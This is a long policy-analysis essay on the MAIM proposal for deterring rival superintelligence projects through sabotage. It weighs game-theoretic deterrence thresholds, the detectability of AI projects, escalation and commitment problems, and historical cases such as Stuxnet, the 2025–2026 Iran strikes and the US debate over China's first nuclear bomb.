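The two-thirds threshold treats the project as a single attempt. If A's research and weights survive an attack, A should lose less from a second failure than from the first. Suppose it would lose 2 instead of 5. To deter the second attempt alone, B would then need more than a 10/12 (83%) chance of stopping it.

The chance to retry also makes the first attempt more attractive. Suppose A expects B to stop it 70% of the time. A single attempt is worth −0.5, so A would not make it. But a second attempt would be worth 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 2 = 1.6, and A would get to make it 70% of the time. The whole plan is worth −0.5 + 0.7 × 1.6 = 0.62, so A would begin. With one retry, the threshold for the first attempt rises from 67% to about 73%. With unlimited retries on the same terms, it rises to about 79%.

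These figures assume that the prize is as large after the delay as before. If B used the time to catch up, *V* would shrink and A would have less reason to try again. This is probably the best answer to the objection that A can always rebuild. B may not need to stop the project forever, and Delaney counts a six-month delay as success. But Hendrycks and Khoja hope to hold off destabilizing projects for some years, which could require stopping several attempts. If B had a 70% chance of stopping each one, it would stop three in a row only about 34% of the time.

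### The Iranian nuclear program

States have more experience sabotaging nuclear programs than AI projects. Hendrycks and colleagues liken covert AI sabotage to Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010 and widely attributed to the United States and Israel. The worm changed the speed of the centrifuges that Iran used to enrich uranium at Natanz, while showing operators normal readings.

The Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington, estimated that Stuxnet might have destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges, a little over a tenth of those installed. Iran replaced them. Estimates of the delay go up to about two years, but the analyst Ivanka Barzashka later argued that Stuxnet caused little or no delay, because Iran's enrichment capacity grew during that period. Iran had roughly 19,000 centrifuges by 2015, when it agreed to give up about two-thirds of them.

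Stuxnet was remarkable as covert sabotage because it did physical damage inside a guarded plant without starting a war. But it could not deter Iran, which did not know about it in advance, and it did not keep Iran's nuclear program stopped.

In June 2025 Israel and then the United States openly bombed Iran's nuclear sites. The United States dropped its most powerful conventional bunker-busting bombs on Fordow, an enrichment plant built inside a mountain. An early American intelligence assessment, leaked to the press, estimated that the strikes had delayed Iran's nuclear program by a few months. The Pentagon later said the delay was one to two years. The head of the International Atomic Energy Agency thought Iran could be enriching uranium again within months. Iran suspended cooperation with the agency, and inspectors lost track of more than 400 kilograms of highly enriched uranium that Iran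 had already produced.

Iran's uranium may have survived the destruction of the plant that produced it, and a model's weights could likewise survive the destruction of the data center that trained it. Weights are even harder to eliminate because, unlike uranium, they can be copied.

The Iranian case, which Hendrycks and Khoja compare with MAIM, shows that a state can delay a rival's program for a long time by combining different kinds of pressure. Iran still had no nuclear weapon when the 2025 strikes began, fifteen years after Stuxnet was discovered. But negotiation and Iran's own choices explain part of that delay, and sabotage had not removed the need for bombing. The attackers were also far stronger than Iran, while China and the United States would each face an opponent with better defenses and more money for rebuilding than Iran had.

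### The attacks on data centers in 2026

Less than a year later, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, and Iran's retaliation partly tested how vulnerable data centers are. On March 1, 2026, drones hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) facilities in the United Arab Emirates, and a nearby explosion damaged a third in Bahrain. According to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE*, the Uptime Institute considers this the first confirmed military attack on a giant cloud computing company.

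The drones damaged the buildings and their power supply, and in some places the water used to fight fires caused more damage. AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026) notes that Amazon's guards, fences and cameras are designed to keep out intruders, not to stop missiles. A computing specialist told AP that the sites are also very hard to hide.

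AWS groups its data centers into zones and its zones into regions, and it designs each region to survive the loss of one zone. The strikes disabled two of the three zones in the Emirates, and several banks, two payment companies and a delivery service reported disruptions. In Bahrain, a second zone failed in April and took the whole region offline.

The damage lasted. In September, Amazon said it could not recover data stored only in the Bahrain region or only in one of the Emirati zones (Markovic, 2026, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain*). It was still replacing equipment in the Emirates and promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027. But most customers had already moved elsewhere, using backups where they had them.

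So a regional power with drones put large computing sites out of action for more than six months, which supports the claim that such sites are easy to disable. It's much less clear that such an attack would stop an AI project for as long. The customers who fared worst had no copy of their data elsewhere, and an AI developer would be careless to keep its weights in only one place. But a bank can rent replacement computing far more easily than a developer can find a spare site big enough for a frontier training run.

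The case also provides little evidence about whether a state would dare to attack a rival's main AI project, because Iran was already at war with the United States and struck American-owned sites in smaller countries. Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had targeted the Bahrain facility because it hosted US military work. Amazon declined to comment on that claim. Commercial customers suffered too, and Hendrycks and colleagues want to prevent this kind of spillover by separating dangerous projects from ordinary services.

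### Hardening and dispersal

A state that expected an attack would try to make its project harder to destroy. Wildeford and Delaney think it could rebuild what it lost, move the training to another facility, spread the work over many sites, or put its data centers underground. They argue that B might then doubt that its sabotage would succeed, and A might doubt that B would try.

Hendrycks and colleagues reply that a buried data center would take an estimated three to five times as long to build as usual, adding several years, and that the total cost could reach several hundred billion dollars. Removing the heat from so many chips underground would be difficult, and expanding the site would be close to impossible if the project later needed ten times as many chips. Rivals could also sabotage the site during construction, or recruit insiders once it was running.

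These objections to burying a project are strong if it has to finish soon, but weaker if superintelligence is ten years away, because A would then have time to build. Iran dug Fordow into a mountain with far fewer resources than a superpower has, although an enrichment plant is much smaller and produces much less heat than the largest data centers.

The best reply to the argument about rebuilding is that a new building is useless without chips. Hendrycks and Khoja say the supply chains for the most advanced AI hardware are so fragile that powerful states could block them for months or years. However, much of this hardware is made in Taiwan, and an attack or blockade there to stop one project would hurt every country that buys advanced chips.

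Dispersing a project could undermine MAIM more than burying it. B would have many targets instead of one, as with a cooling program that flies from many airfields. Suppose B has an 80% chance of disabling any one site. If A has a single site, B's chance is above the two-thirds threshold and A is deterred. If A has four sites and can continue as long as one survives, B has to disable all four. If the attacks succeed or fail independently, B's chance of stopping A falls to about 41%, and A goes ahead.

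Continuing with one site in four might be too slow to matter, though. That depends on how well a developer can train and run a frontier model across distant sites, and on how much computing it needs. Wildeford and Delaney expect distributed training to make projects less dependent on particular facilities. In his own later review, Delaney counters that computing is currently very centralized and relatively easy to sabotage. Both can be right, since projects could rely on a few facilities now and become less dependent on them over time.

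A commenter who defended MAIM under Wildeford and Delaney's essay accepted that AI projects might not stay vulnerable to sabotage. Developers may need centralized computing less, and governments may make their projects harder to spy on. The commenter suggested that states preferring mutual vulnerability could agree to keep their computing centralized anyway. Like the recommendation against fortifying projects, this would require each rival to trust the other to stay vulnerable.

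Even without such an agreement, dispersal might not protect against a cyberattack. Parker and Irvine point out that one might conceivably disable an entire cooling system at once, however widely its owner had spread the aircraft. The same could happen to an AI project whose sites all run the same software. The four attacks in the example would then no longer be independent, and B's chance of stopping the project could be close to the 80% it had against a single site.

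## Whether a rival would see a dangerous AI project in time

A state cannot sabotage a project it hasn't noticed, and a builder that expects to stay hidden has little to fear from sabotage. This problem doesn't arise in the 2018 game, because B always sees whether A has cooled the climate. That assumption is fair for a large cooling program but poor for AI, because outsiders can tell little about how dangerous an AI project is from the parts they can see.

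### What a cooling program would give away

A state that wanted to cool the planet would have to move huge quantities of sulfur to its airfields and fly it into the stratosphere, year after year. Smith, Alberola and colleagues (2026) concluded in *On the detectability by uninvolved parties of covert stratospheric aerosol injection programs* that a state could not do this without other countries knowing. Satellites already monitor sulfur from individual sources on the ground, and the same instruments could detect the plumes shortly after release. People could also spot the fleet of aircraft. Either method would expose the program long before it affected another country's climate, and neither requires a spy agency. Physics World's *Could an anti-global-warming atmospheric spraying programme really work?* reports a similar conclusion from research on the cost of delivering the sulfur.

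A small experiment might release only a few hundred kilograms of sulfur dioxide, and detecting it would probably require more sensitive satellites, according to Li and Boucher (2026) in *Satellite and Model Data to Inform Solar Radiation Modification Techniques*, a report for the European Space Agency. Sellitto, Kosary and colleagues (2026), in *The enhanced capabilities of mid-infrared limb emission sounding to observe stratospheric aerosol*, simulated a proposed instrument that could detect releases of a few tons to some tens of tons within hours or days. Existing satellites cannot do this, and Sellitto and colleagues know of no plans to launch one that could. In the United States, scientists use balloons carrying particle counters to look for amounts that satellites miss, according to NOAA (2024), the federal weather and ocean agency.

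Lange, Niemeier and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the ability of satellite occultation instruments to monitor possible geoengineering experiments*, simulated amounts between these extremes, with one or two million tons of sulfur a year released continuously above the Equator. They calculated what an instrument like one now on the International Space Station would record. That instrument measures sunlight through the edge of the atmosphere at about 30 sunrises and sunsets a day, and the dimming shows how many particles are in the way.

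After allowing for measurement errors and natural variation, Lange and colleagues found that the instrument could detect both amounts once the particle layer had built up, which took about two years. It probably could not detect the smaller program only a month after it began, when the aircraft would have released about 83,000 tons. Their measure of natural variation comes from 2002 to 2004, when the stratosphere was unusually clear, so a volcanic eruption or smoke from large wildfires could delay detection. But they tested only one kind of instrument. The satellites that Smith and colleagues have in mind look for fresh plumes of sulfur dioxide and might find the program much sooner.

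### Seeing the particles and measuring the cooling

Measuring the particles' effect on the climate would take longer. Parker and colleagues point out that no single flight would have a detectable effect on the global climate. In the simulation by Lange and colleagues, a million tons of sulfur a year reduces the heating of the planet by about 0.3 watts per square meter. That would eventually cool the world by about 0.16°C, according to the conversion Heyen and colleagues used to calibrate their model. El Niño, a periodic warming of the Pacific, can change the global average temperature by a similar amount from one year to the next. B might therefore need years of measurements to be sure that a program of this size had cooled the planet at all.

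This delay hardly weakens deterrence, because B can respond as soon as it knows that A is releasing particles on a large scale, without waiting to measure the damage. The delay matters more in disputes over harm, since B might blame A for a drought that would have happened anyway. Checking that A is keeping to an agreed amount is also harder than noticing that it has started. Reflective, a research organization, wants scientists to model in advance what releases of different sizes, at different places and times, would look like, so that observers could tell them apart.

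Cooling is easy to monitor because it becomes more visible as its effects grow. A program small enough to hide is too small to change another country's climate. An AI project may not become easier to detect as it becomes more dangerous, since a better algorithm could make it much more dangerous without requiring any new buildings.

### What outsiders can learn about an AI project

A rival would want to know how much computing power a project has, what its AI can do, and how close the project is to a dangerous threshold such as fully automated AI research.

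Computing power is the easiest part of an AI project to observe. The research organization Epoch AI tracks large AI data centers using satellite images and public documents. The biggest are designed to draw a gigawatt or more, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. A superpower's intelligence agencies can presumably track them even better. But a data center would look much the same from outside whether its chips were used to answer questions from the public, train a new model or run thousands of AI systems that do research.

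A developer can hide an AI's abilities until it chooses to show them. In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. It published the proofs, which three former medalists had graded, but said it would not release a model that good at mathematics for several months. Outsiders could judge the model's ability only because OpenAI published them. A government that feared sabotage could keep a similar model secret, and satellite images of its data centers would not reveal it.

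A rival would find it even harder to judge how close a project is to a threshold. Skill in mathematics is only weak evidence that an AI could replace the people who design AI systems. The rival would also need to know how well the AI performed in the developer's own research and whether the managers intended to let it work unsupervised, which they might not have decided yet.

Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that the MAIM proposal relies too heavily on chips, data centers and total computing power. He thinks new algorithms, model designs and more efficient ways of learning from data could matter just as much. His example is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025 that cost considerably less to develop than leading American models and surprised senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations.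 But it did not put China ahead, so it is better evidence that a country can catch up unnoticed than that it can take a commanding lead unnoticed.

The number of projects also makes them harder to watch. Arnold counts at least a dozen American developers working on frontier models, some at several sites, and more in allied countries. He still thinks China has the easier task, because security at American companies is lax and spies have more freedom in an open society. Chinese companies are probably harder to infiltrate. They often publish their models, but a rival sees only what they choose to release. If he is right, China could watch an American project more reliably than the United States could watch a Chinese one, and an American project would be easier to deter.

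Either state could also mislead the other. Arnold expects a state that fears sabotage to spread false information that makes its AI seem less advanced. Wildeford and Delaney suggest that the United States, if unwilling to accept MAIM, could deliberately make it hard for China to judge how advanced American AI is or where to strike.

### How much spies could find out

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that intelligence agencies would readily spy on a rival's AI, since they already spy on far less important technology. The two also describe security at most AI companies as remarkably lax. A state with good spies might therefore read the developers' messages and test results instead of guessing at their progress from the size of their buildings.

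This reply is strong while security stays weak, but it is a less convincing reason to expect good warning in a crisis, when a government starting a secret project would have strong reason to protect it. Even complete access might leave B uncertain. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute points out in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that developers cannot reliably predict how good their next model will be at a task such as finding software vulnerabilities. A foreign agency that stole their forecasts would get the same errors, and would also have to interpret the developers' private opinions.

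Spying can also make the rivalry worse. Arnold notes that an agent who can monitor a project may also be able to steal from it. If A discovers B's agents, it cannot easily tell whether B wants reassurance or a copy of the model. During the Cold War, the superpowers tolerated some spying because it helped each understand the other's forces, but a few botched missions still came close to causing dangerous escalation. Unlike a spy who stole missile secrets and still had to build the missile, a spy who steals a model's weights gets most of what the developer has built.

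### Where to draw the line

Abecassis tests MAIM against seven conditions for successful deterrence. In terms of a builder A and a saboteur B, they are:

1. A cannot get what B wants to prevent without crossing a particular line.
2. B can tell when A crosses it.
3. B can explain clearly where it is.
4. A believes that B is able to carry out its threat.
5. A believes that B is willing to do so.
6. The threatened cost outweighs what A expects to gain.
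7. A takes costs and benefits into account when it decides.

Abecassis thinks MAIM's main flaw is that it lacks a clear line B can monitor. He thinks the line Hendrycks proposes, fully automated AI research, would leave almost no room for error. A company might already have AIs writing ordinary software without supervision and could assign them to AI research at short notice. B would have to notice the change and respond before the research produced something decisive.

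A could also approach the line gradually. Suppose its AIs do a tenth of its research this year, a quarter next year and half the year after. Each increase looks like ordinary progress, and none seems to justify an attack on a great power. Strategists call this "salami slicing", because the aggressor takes a thin slice at a time. A cooling program could grow slowly too, but B could measure the particle layer and choose an amount at which to respond. There is no comparable measure of how much of a company's research its AIs do, and the company itself might struggle to produce one.

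B could draw the line earlier, at the ability to automate research. This would give it more time, but Abecassis sees several difficulties. AI systems tend to improve at many things at once, so a model trained to write commercial software will probably also be better at AI research. Developers can also improve a model after training by giving it new tools and instructions, so a model that was safely below the line when B's spies learned of it might be above it a few months later.

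His own suggestion is to draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centers. B could monitor these almost as easily as it could monitor a fleet of high-altitude aircraft. But the world would give up or delay many benefits of advanced AI, because the line would also stop projects that threatened nobody. B therefore has to choose between a line it can monitor and one that only dangerous projects would cross. It doesn't face this choice with large-scale cooling, because the particles it can see also cause the harm.

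Hendrycks and colleagues hope that B could use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, which would show when sabotage was justified. Abecassis finds this circular. If B cannot tell when sabotage is justified, A has little reason to fear the threat, so the threat will not get B the inspections. B could instead threaten ordinary AI services or targets unrelated to AI until A let inspectors in, but A would probably regard that as blackmail.

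Hendrycks and Khoja propose starting with spying and fairly vague limits, then using the resulting pressure to get better information and set more precise limits. This avoids the circularity if spying is already good enough to make the first threats believable. Their argument about lax security therefore has to show that spying already works that well, which is a much stronger claim than that states will try to watch each other.

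### Whether a vague line can deter

Hendrycks and Khoja also deny that deterrence needs a precise line. American generals have indicated that the United States might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on its infrastructure with nuclear weapons. They have not said exactly how destructive the attack would have to be, and no rival has tested the threshold by taking down the power grid. Laws also use vague words such as "reasonable" and still influence how people behave. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that vagueness has limits, and that a threat to attack any project that reaches "AGI" would be too ill-defined to guide anyone.

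The power-grid example supports part of their case, since an attacker can be deterred without knowing how the United States would respond. But only the response is uncertain there, because everyone would notice if the grid went down. A state watching an AI project may not know whether the event it fears has happened. Courts can interpret "reasonable" flexibly partly because they examine the evidence afterward, whereas B would have to act beforehand.

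Hendrycks and Khoja think that early, mild sabotage could make B's limits clear if talks fail to do so. A would learn that it had gone too far while it could still stop. This could work if A recognized the damage as sabotage and B had judged the project correctly. If B had attacked a harmless project by mistake, A would learn only that restraint did not protect it.

The available time is also in dispute. Abecassis says automated research might move too fast for rivals to identify it and respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections have it taking months to years to produce superintelligence, and a commenter defending MAIM under Wildeford and Delaney's essay thought it would be slow and noticeable. B can make several mistakes and still intervene if the process takes two years, but with only three months, it may spend most of that time confirming its spies' reports. Nobody has observed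 such a process, so governments would have to plan without knowing which estimate was right.

### Misses and false alarms

Missing a project reduces B's chance of stopping it, however good its sabotage is. In the earlier example, where A gains 10 from success and loses 5 if B stops it, A holds back only if that chance is above two-thirds. Suppose B would certainly act on what it found, and its sabotage would work 70% of the time. If B were sure to notice the project, A would be deterred. If B has only an 80% chance of noticing it in time, its chance of stopping A falls to

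0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56.

This is below two-thirds, so deterrence fails. The project is worth 0.44 × 10 − 0.56 × 5 = 1.6 to A. To deter A with the same sabotage, B would need more than a 95% chance of noticing in time. A can also lower B's chance of noticing by spending money on secrecy, which may be cheaper than putting a data center underground.

B might catch more dangerous projects by acting on weaker evidence, but it would also attack more harmless ones. Arnold imagines that the United States sees China stockpiling advanced chips and concludes that China is racing toward superintelligence, when it is really preparing a national cloud computing service. American sabotage could then start a needless conflict.

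False alarms also weaken deterrence, because B may attack A even if A holds back. Suppose B mistakes A's ordinary AI work for a dangerous project 20% of the time, and a successful attack again gives A a payoff of −5. Holding back is then worth −0.2 × 0.7 × 5 = −0.7 to A. If B noticed every dangerous project, starting one would be worth 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 5 = −0.5, so A would still do better by starting. With these numbers, even perfect detection deters A only if B's false alarm rate is below one in seven.

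B may still choose to act on unreliable warnings. Suppose it thinks there is a 10% chance that A has begun a dangerous project. Its agencies would raise the alarm in 80% of cases if A had begun, and in 20% if A had not. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an alarm is genuine is

(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.31.

More than two-thirds of alarms would be false. Even so, if B's sabotage works 70% of the time and B ignores the harm from a justified attack, attacking is worthwhile when the harm from A's project is more than about 3.2 times the harm from a mistaken attack. A government that expected A to dominate it permanently would probably think the harm was that large. But it might wait if it thought a mistaken attack could start a nuclear war.

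Arnold fears that this reasoning could reinforce itself. If A suspects that B is about to attack because of a false alarm, A has a reason to attack first, and B knows this. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but they say the problem comes from racing to build superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. This is a reasonable defense of their recommendations, which include measures to improve visibility, but it doesn't support the prediction that the threat of sabotage will keep states from racing.

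### When B has to choose without seeing

These errors help determine which climate model fits AI better. In the 2018 game, A moves first and B sees the move before responding. In the 2019 model, the countries choose at the same time, and they clash unless a treaty prevents it or both want cooling. In game theory, two moves count as simultaneous if neither player knows the other's choice when making its own, even if one acts months earlier. So if B fails to notice A's secret AI project, their moves count as simultaneous.

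The payoffs that Heyen and colleagues assigned to the 2018 game show how much this matters. Applied to an AI project, with A's payoff first in each pair, they are:

| | B does nothing | B sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| A builds | 1, −2 | −1, −1 |
| A holds back | 0, 0 | −2, −2 |

If B can see what A does, it sabotages any project A has started and otherwise leaves A alone. A then gets −1 if it builds and 0 if it doesn't, so it holds back. If B can't see what A does, A does better by building, whether or not B attacks. B expects this and attacks, so both get −1.

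Real visibility would fall somewhere between these cases. Suppose B finds out in time what A has done with probability *v*, and otherwise has to guess. When B finds out, building leaves A worse off by 1 than holding back. When B has to guess, its choice can't depend on what A has done, and building leaves A better off by 1 whether B attacks or not. A therefore builds if

1 − *v* > *v*, which means *v* < ½.

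If B's chance of seeing the project is below one-half, A builds, and B attacks even when it sees nothing because it expects a project. Above one-half, A holds back and B has no reason to attack. A modest loss of visibility near this threshold could therefore make deterrence fail and lead B to attack. The threshold depends on these payoffs and on the assumption that sabotage always works. If sabotage often failed, B would need a higher chance of seeing the project to deter A.

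A large cooling program is probably well above any such threshold, but an AI project could be above or below it. B can see the data centers but not the decision to automate research, which takes place inside them. This makes the AI case more like the 2019 model. If Arnold is right about security, an American builder has more reason to expect discovery than a Chinese one, so the game between the two countries could depend on which of them was ahead.

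Better visibility would not always help. Heyen and colleagues note that if B would gain from counteracting A even when A had done nothing, the two countries clash whichever moves first. In the climate case, B would be a country that wants a warmer world. In the AI case, B could be a competitor in the race that would attack no matter what its spies reported, so A would have no reason to hold back.

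## Escalation when the prize may be a decisive advantage

A state that sabotages its rival's AI project has to expect a response and then decide whether to respond in turn. The counter-geoengineering models include such contests, but in them each side eventually reaches a point where escalating further isn't worthwhile. If an AI lead could give one state a decisive strategic advantage, both sides would have reason to escalate much further.

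### Why a contest over temperature stays limited

A climate clash settles at a fixed level in the 2019 model because each extra degree costs more than the last. In the worked example, a state makes up two-thirds of any change it dislikes. Suppose some new worry leads A to cool by one more degree. B warms by an extra 2/3 of a degree, A adds another 4/9 of a degree of cooling, and B adds 8/27 of warming. The reactions keep shrinking, and A's extra cooling comes to

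1 + 4/9 + (4/9)² + … = 1 / (1 − 4/9) = 1.8°C.

B's extra warming comes to 1.2°C, and the contest stops there.

However, the limit depends on how much the two sides care. If both cared ten times as much about the temperature, each reaction would be about 95% as large as the one before, and A would end up cooling by 51°C while B warmed by 49°C. No real program could do this, but the example shows that rising costs limit a contest less when the stakes are higher. In most disputes about temperature, the stakes would be moderate, because a government that gave up would have to live with a climate it disliked but could try again later.

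The climate responds slowly, which also gives governments time to negotiate. But Parker and colleagues warn that brinkmanship could turn into an "arms race" that endangers people everywhere, including in countries that took no part.

Such a race could last a long time even if both governments were rational. Suppose a government would lose 10 units by giving in and spends 1 unit for each further year it continues. It does better to continue for another year if it thinks the other side has more than a 10% chance of giving in during that year. Money it has already spent doesn't affect this choice. After 15 years, both governments may have spent more than either would have lost by giving in at the start.

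### When the prize is much larger

In the earlier AI project example, the prize was worth 10 to A, and B needed more than a two-thirds chance of stopping the project. If the prize is worth 100 and A still loses 5 when B stops the project, the threshold rises to 100/105, or about 95%.

B is unlikely to be that good at sabotage. With the earlier chances of 80% for noticing the project and 70% for then stopping it, B succeeds 56% of the time. To deter A at that rate, B has to make failure more expensive. The loss *L* must satisfy

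*L* > 100 × 0.44 / 0.56 ≈ 79.

The failed project accounts for only 5 of this, so B would have to threaten another 74 in damage to A's economy, armed forces or cities.

A might doubt that B would carry out this threat, because B would have nothing to gain from risking a war if the sabotage worked, and A may soon be too powerful to punish if it failed. B could instead punish A as soon as it discovered the project, before either side knew whether the sabotage had worked. To deter A, the punishment would then have to make A lose more than about 52, because B has an 80% chance of imposing it and A's project is otherwise worth 0.44 × 100 − 0.56 × 5 = 41.2. That is still about ten times what A loses from the sabotage.

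A larger prize also makes B more willing to fight. Let *q* be B's confidence that A's project is dangerous, *s* the chance that an attack would stop it, *H* the harm B would avoid and *C* the expected cost of escalation. B gains by attacking if

*q* × *s* × *H* > *C*.

If B is 30% confident that the project is dangerous, its attack has a 70% chance of success and the harm is 10, it will accept an expected cost of up to 2.1. If the harm is 100, it will accept up to 21. Suppose the only cost is the chance of a nuclear war, which B thinks would be ten times as bad as being dominated. B would then attack if the chance of war was below 2.1%. If B were certain that the project was dangerous, it would accept a chance of up to 7%.

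In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), Fearon compares conflict between great powers before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. He compares an intense conflict between nuclear powers to an auction, because even a side losing on the battlefield can raise the risk of nuclear war. The outcome therefore depends heavily on which side cares more.

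This favors B if B fears for its survival while A only hopes for dominance. A would then probably back down, as the MAIM proposal requires. But A's leaders may believe that if they stop, B will build a superintelligence and dominate them. Both sides would then think their survival was at stake, and neither would have an obvious reason to stop bidding.

Threatening an equal response would do little to prevent the first attack. Karl Mueller of RAND, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, points out that a state losing the AI race might gladly give up its own AI sector to destroy its rival's, as a chess player would trade a rook for a queen. A therefore has to threaten something B values more than its AI projects. Both governments would have reason to threaten targets well beyond AI, although neither cares about those targets for their own sake.

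According to Delaney, China does not seem to have long-range missiles that American commanders would recognize as non-nuclear if China fired them at the United States. A conventional strike on an American data center could therefore look like the start of a nuclear war. This might make China especially reluctant to use such missiles, but it also means that a limited strike might escalate.

### Promises a winner could break

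To avoid a destructive war, A could offer B a share of the benefits of its AI project if B lets A finish it. But B has reason to doubt this promise, because A would have to keep it after B could no longer hurt A. Political scientists call this a commitment problem.

For example, suppose the two states could share benefits worth 100. If they fought now, A could expect 45 and B 25, and the fighting would destroy the rest. Both would therefore prefer any division that gives B between 25 and 55. A offers B 40. But once A is dominant, it can keep all 100. B can foresee this, so it may fight for 25 instead of trusting A to hand over 40, even though both states know they would be better off if A kept its promise.

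Whether B fights depends heavily on how fast the balance of power shifts. Suppose A can hand over 10 before its lead grows. If B could still get 20 by fighting next year, waiting is worth at least 30 to it, and it has no reason to fight now. If B would be so weak next year that it could get only 5 by fighting, waiting is worth as little as 15, and B is better off fighting now. A slow shift, unlike a sudden one, lets A make concessions in stages while B can still enforce the bargain.

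*Against racing to AGI* lists preventive war among the catastrophic risks of advanced AI and calls it especially plausible if the leading state cannot credibly promise not to dominate other states. Delaney suggests that the United States might try to make such a promise credible by writing into its AI's governing rules that the AI must not help overthrow foreign governments and must block any attempt to build a new AI without this safeguard. Delaney thinks the United States may be unwilling to restrict itself this much. China would also have to verify that the AI followed those rules and that the United States had no other AI in reserve.

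A dominant state might still leave its rivals alone. Delaney distinguishes a decisive advantage, which makes victory almost certain, from an overwhelming one, which also makes victory possible with almost no losses. With a merely decisive advantage, the United States might prefer trade and economic growth to an expensive confrontation with China, especially if a few Chinese warheads could still reach American cities. But Delaney notes that the United States might instead want to weaken China before China caught up. Chinese leaders would have to guess which a future American government would choose.

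B's threat also has a deadline, because a state that reaches superintelligence may be able to prevent any further attack. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* says this would in effect give the faster state a veto over its rival's strategy of sabotage. In the 2018 climate game, the objecting state held the veto. As the deadline approaches, B has to attack or lose the option, and A has more reason to expect an attack.

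### The debate over China's first nuclear bomb

The United States faced a milder version of this problem in the early 1960s. Mao Zedong had ordered a full-scale nuclear weapons program in January 1955, and by the end of 1960 American intelligence expected a first test around 1963. According to The Diplomat's *How a State Department Study Prevented Nuclear War With China* (2017), American intelligence warned in a 1960 estimate that a nuclear-armed China would be more likely to "miscalculate risks". *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) reports that President Kennedy thought a Chinese test would likely be the worst event of the decade.

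American officials considered a range of options much like the escalation ladder in the MAIM proposal. Kennedy wondered aloud whether an "anonymous airplane" could destroy the Chinese facilities. In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior military officers, sent the defense secretary a study of possible measures, from diplomatic pressure to nuclear attacks on the weapons plants. Officials began contingency planning for air attacks. After Taiwan's intelligence chief visited Washington that September, the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and the Pentagon became more interested in covert action, including a raid by Taiwanese commandos.

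Kennedy hoped the Soviet Union would help. But its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, showed no interest when Kennedy raised the subject in June 1961, and the Soviet ambassador avoided it in May 1963. Without Soviet help, the United States would have faced the political consequences alone.

Several other doubts discouraged an attack. The Joint Chiefs found "no guarantee" that even open military force would make China accept a ban on nuclear tests. Robert Johnson, a State Department analyst, thought an attack might not eliminate China's nuclear capability and that China could rebuild in any case. In papers described in *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964* (Burr and Richelson, 2001), he also warned of lasting political damage. In September 1964, President Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers opposed an unprovoked attack by the United States alone. The president was campaigning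 for election and wanted to avoid a confrontation.

China tested its bomb on October 16, 1964. The bomb used enriched uranium, although American analysts had expected plutonium. As late as 1962, the CIA had not realized that a plant at Lanzhou was designed to enrich uranium. An attack planned on the assumption that China needed plutonium might have missed Lanzhou, the most important plant. After the test, American officials still discussed force, but the most senior ones thought it viable only if China first committed a major act of aggression. The government monitored the program, looked for ways to slow it through trade controls, and otherwise accepted that China had the bomb.

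These reasons fit the condition for an attack given earlier. Poor intelligence and the prospect of rebuilding lowered the chance of lasting success, and the lack of a Soviet partner made the likely consequences of an attack worse. Robert Johnson also lowered the estimate of the harm from a Chinese bomb, concluding by late 1963 that it would not change the balance of power in East Asia. A State Department study from October of that year, published by the National Security Archive, treated the bomb as useful to China mainly for deterring attacks on its own territory.

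The case is somewhat reassuring. The United States did not attack, even though China could not yet retaliate with nuclear weapons. Today each country could devastate the other, so attacking would be even riskier. Washington also had almost four years between the 1960 estimates and the test, and the analysts grew less alarmed during that time.

But the United States could have recovered from misjudging China's bomb, because it had thousands of nuclear weapons and China would have only a few for years. A government that expected its rival to gain a permanent and decisive lead could not plan to adapt later. The case is therefore better evidence of how governments treat a rival that is catching up than of how they would treat one that was about to win.

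### The RAND critique

Eight days after Hendrycks and colleagues published their proposal, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND responded with a commentary, *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*. In his later essay, Mazarr summarizes their main objections. They doubted that either the United States or China could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. They also saw no obvious point at which an attack would become justified. Each side would therefore watch the other with near-paranoid intensity, which could produce a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

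Supporters of MAIM can answer the first objection by pointing out that B doesn't have to destroy everything and can use quieter methods than missiles. They can answer the last by repeating Hendrycks and Khoja's argument that the danger comes from racing and would exist without MAIM.

One reader of Delaney's essay goes further and argues that low-level sabotage could make war less likely. After a cyberattack, American officials who wanted to hit back could easily do so with a cyberattack of their own. Officials who wanted a wider war would have to win the argument against both the doves and those who preferred to continue covert operations. This seems plausible, since states already attack each other's networks without going to war.

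These replies work best when the stakes are moderate. Quiet sabotage is unlikely to start a war, but at a success rate of 56% it won't deter a state that expects an enormous prize. Rehman and colleagues consider the threats that might deter such a state either not credible or dangerous. Supporters could still value quiet sabotage for the delay it causes, as Hendrycks and Khoja do. But to get that delay, B would have to carry out the sabotage, perhaps repeatedly, and each attack would bring some risk of escalation.

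Mazarr also thinks MAIM reverses the logic that kept the nuclear peace, because it makes striking first the policy. He would rather disperse, conceal and defend AI projects so that an attack on them would fail. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) likewise proposes deterring conflict by making the American AI industry more resilient.

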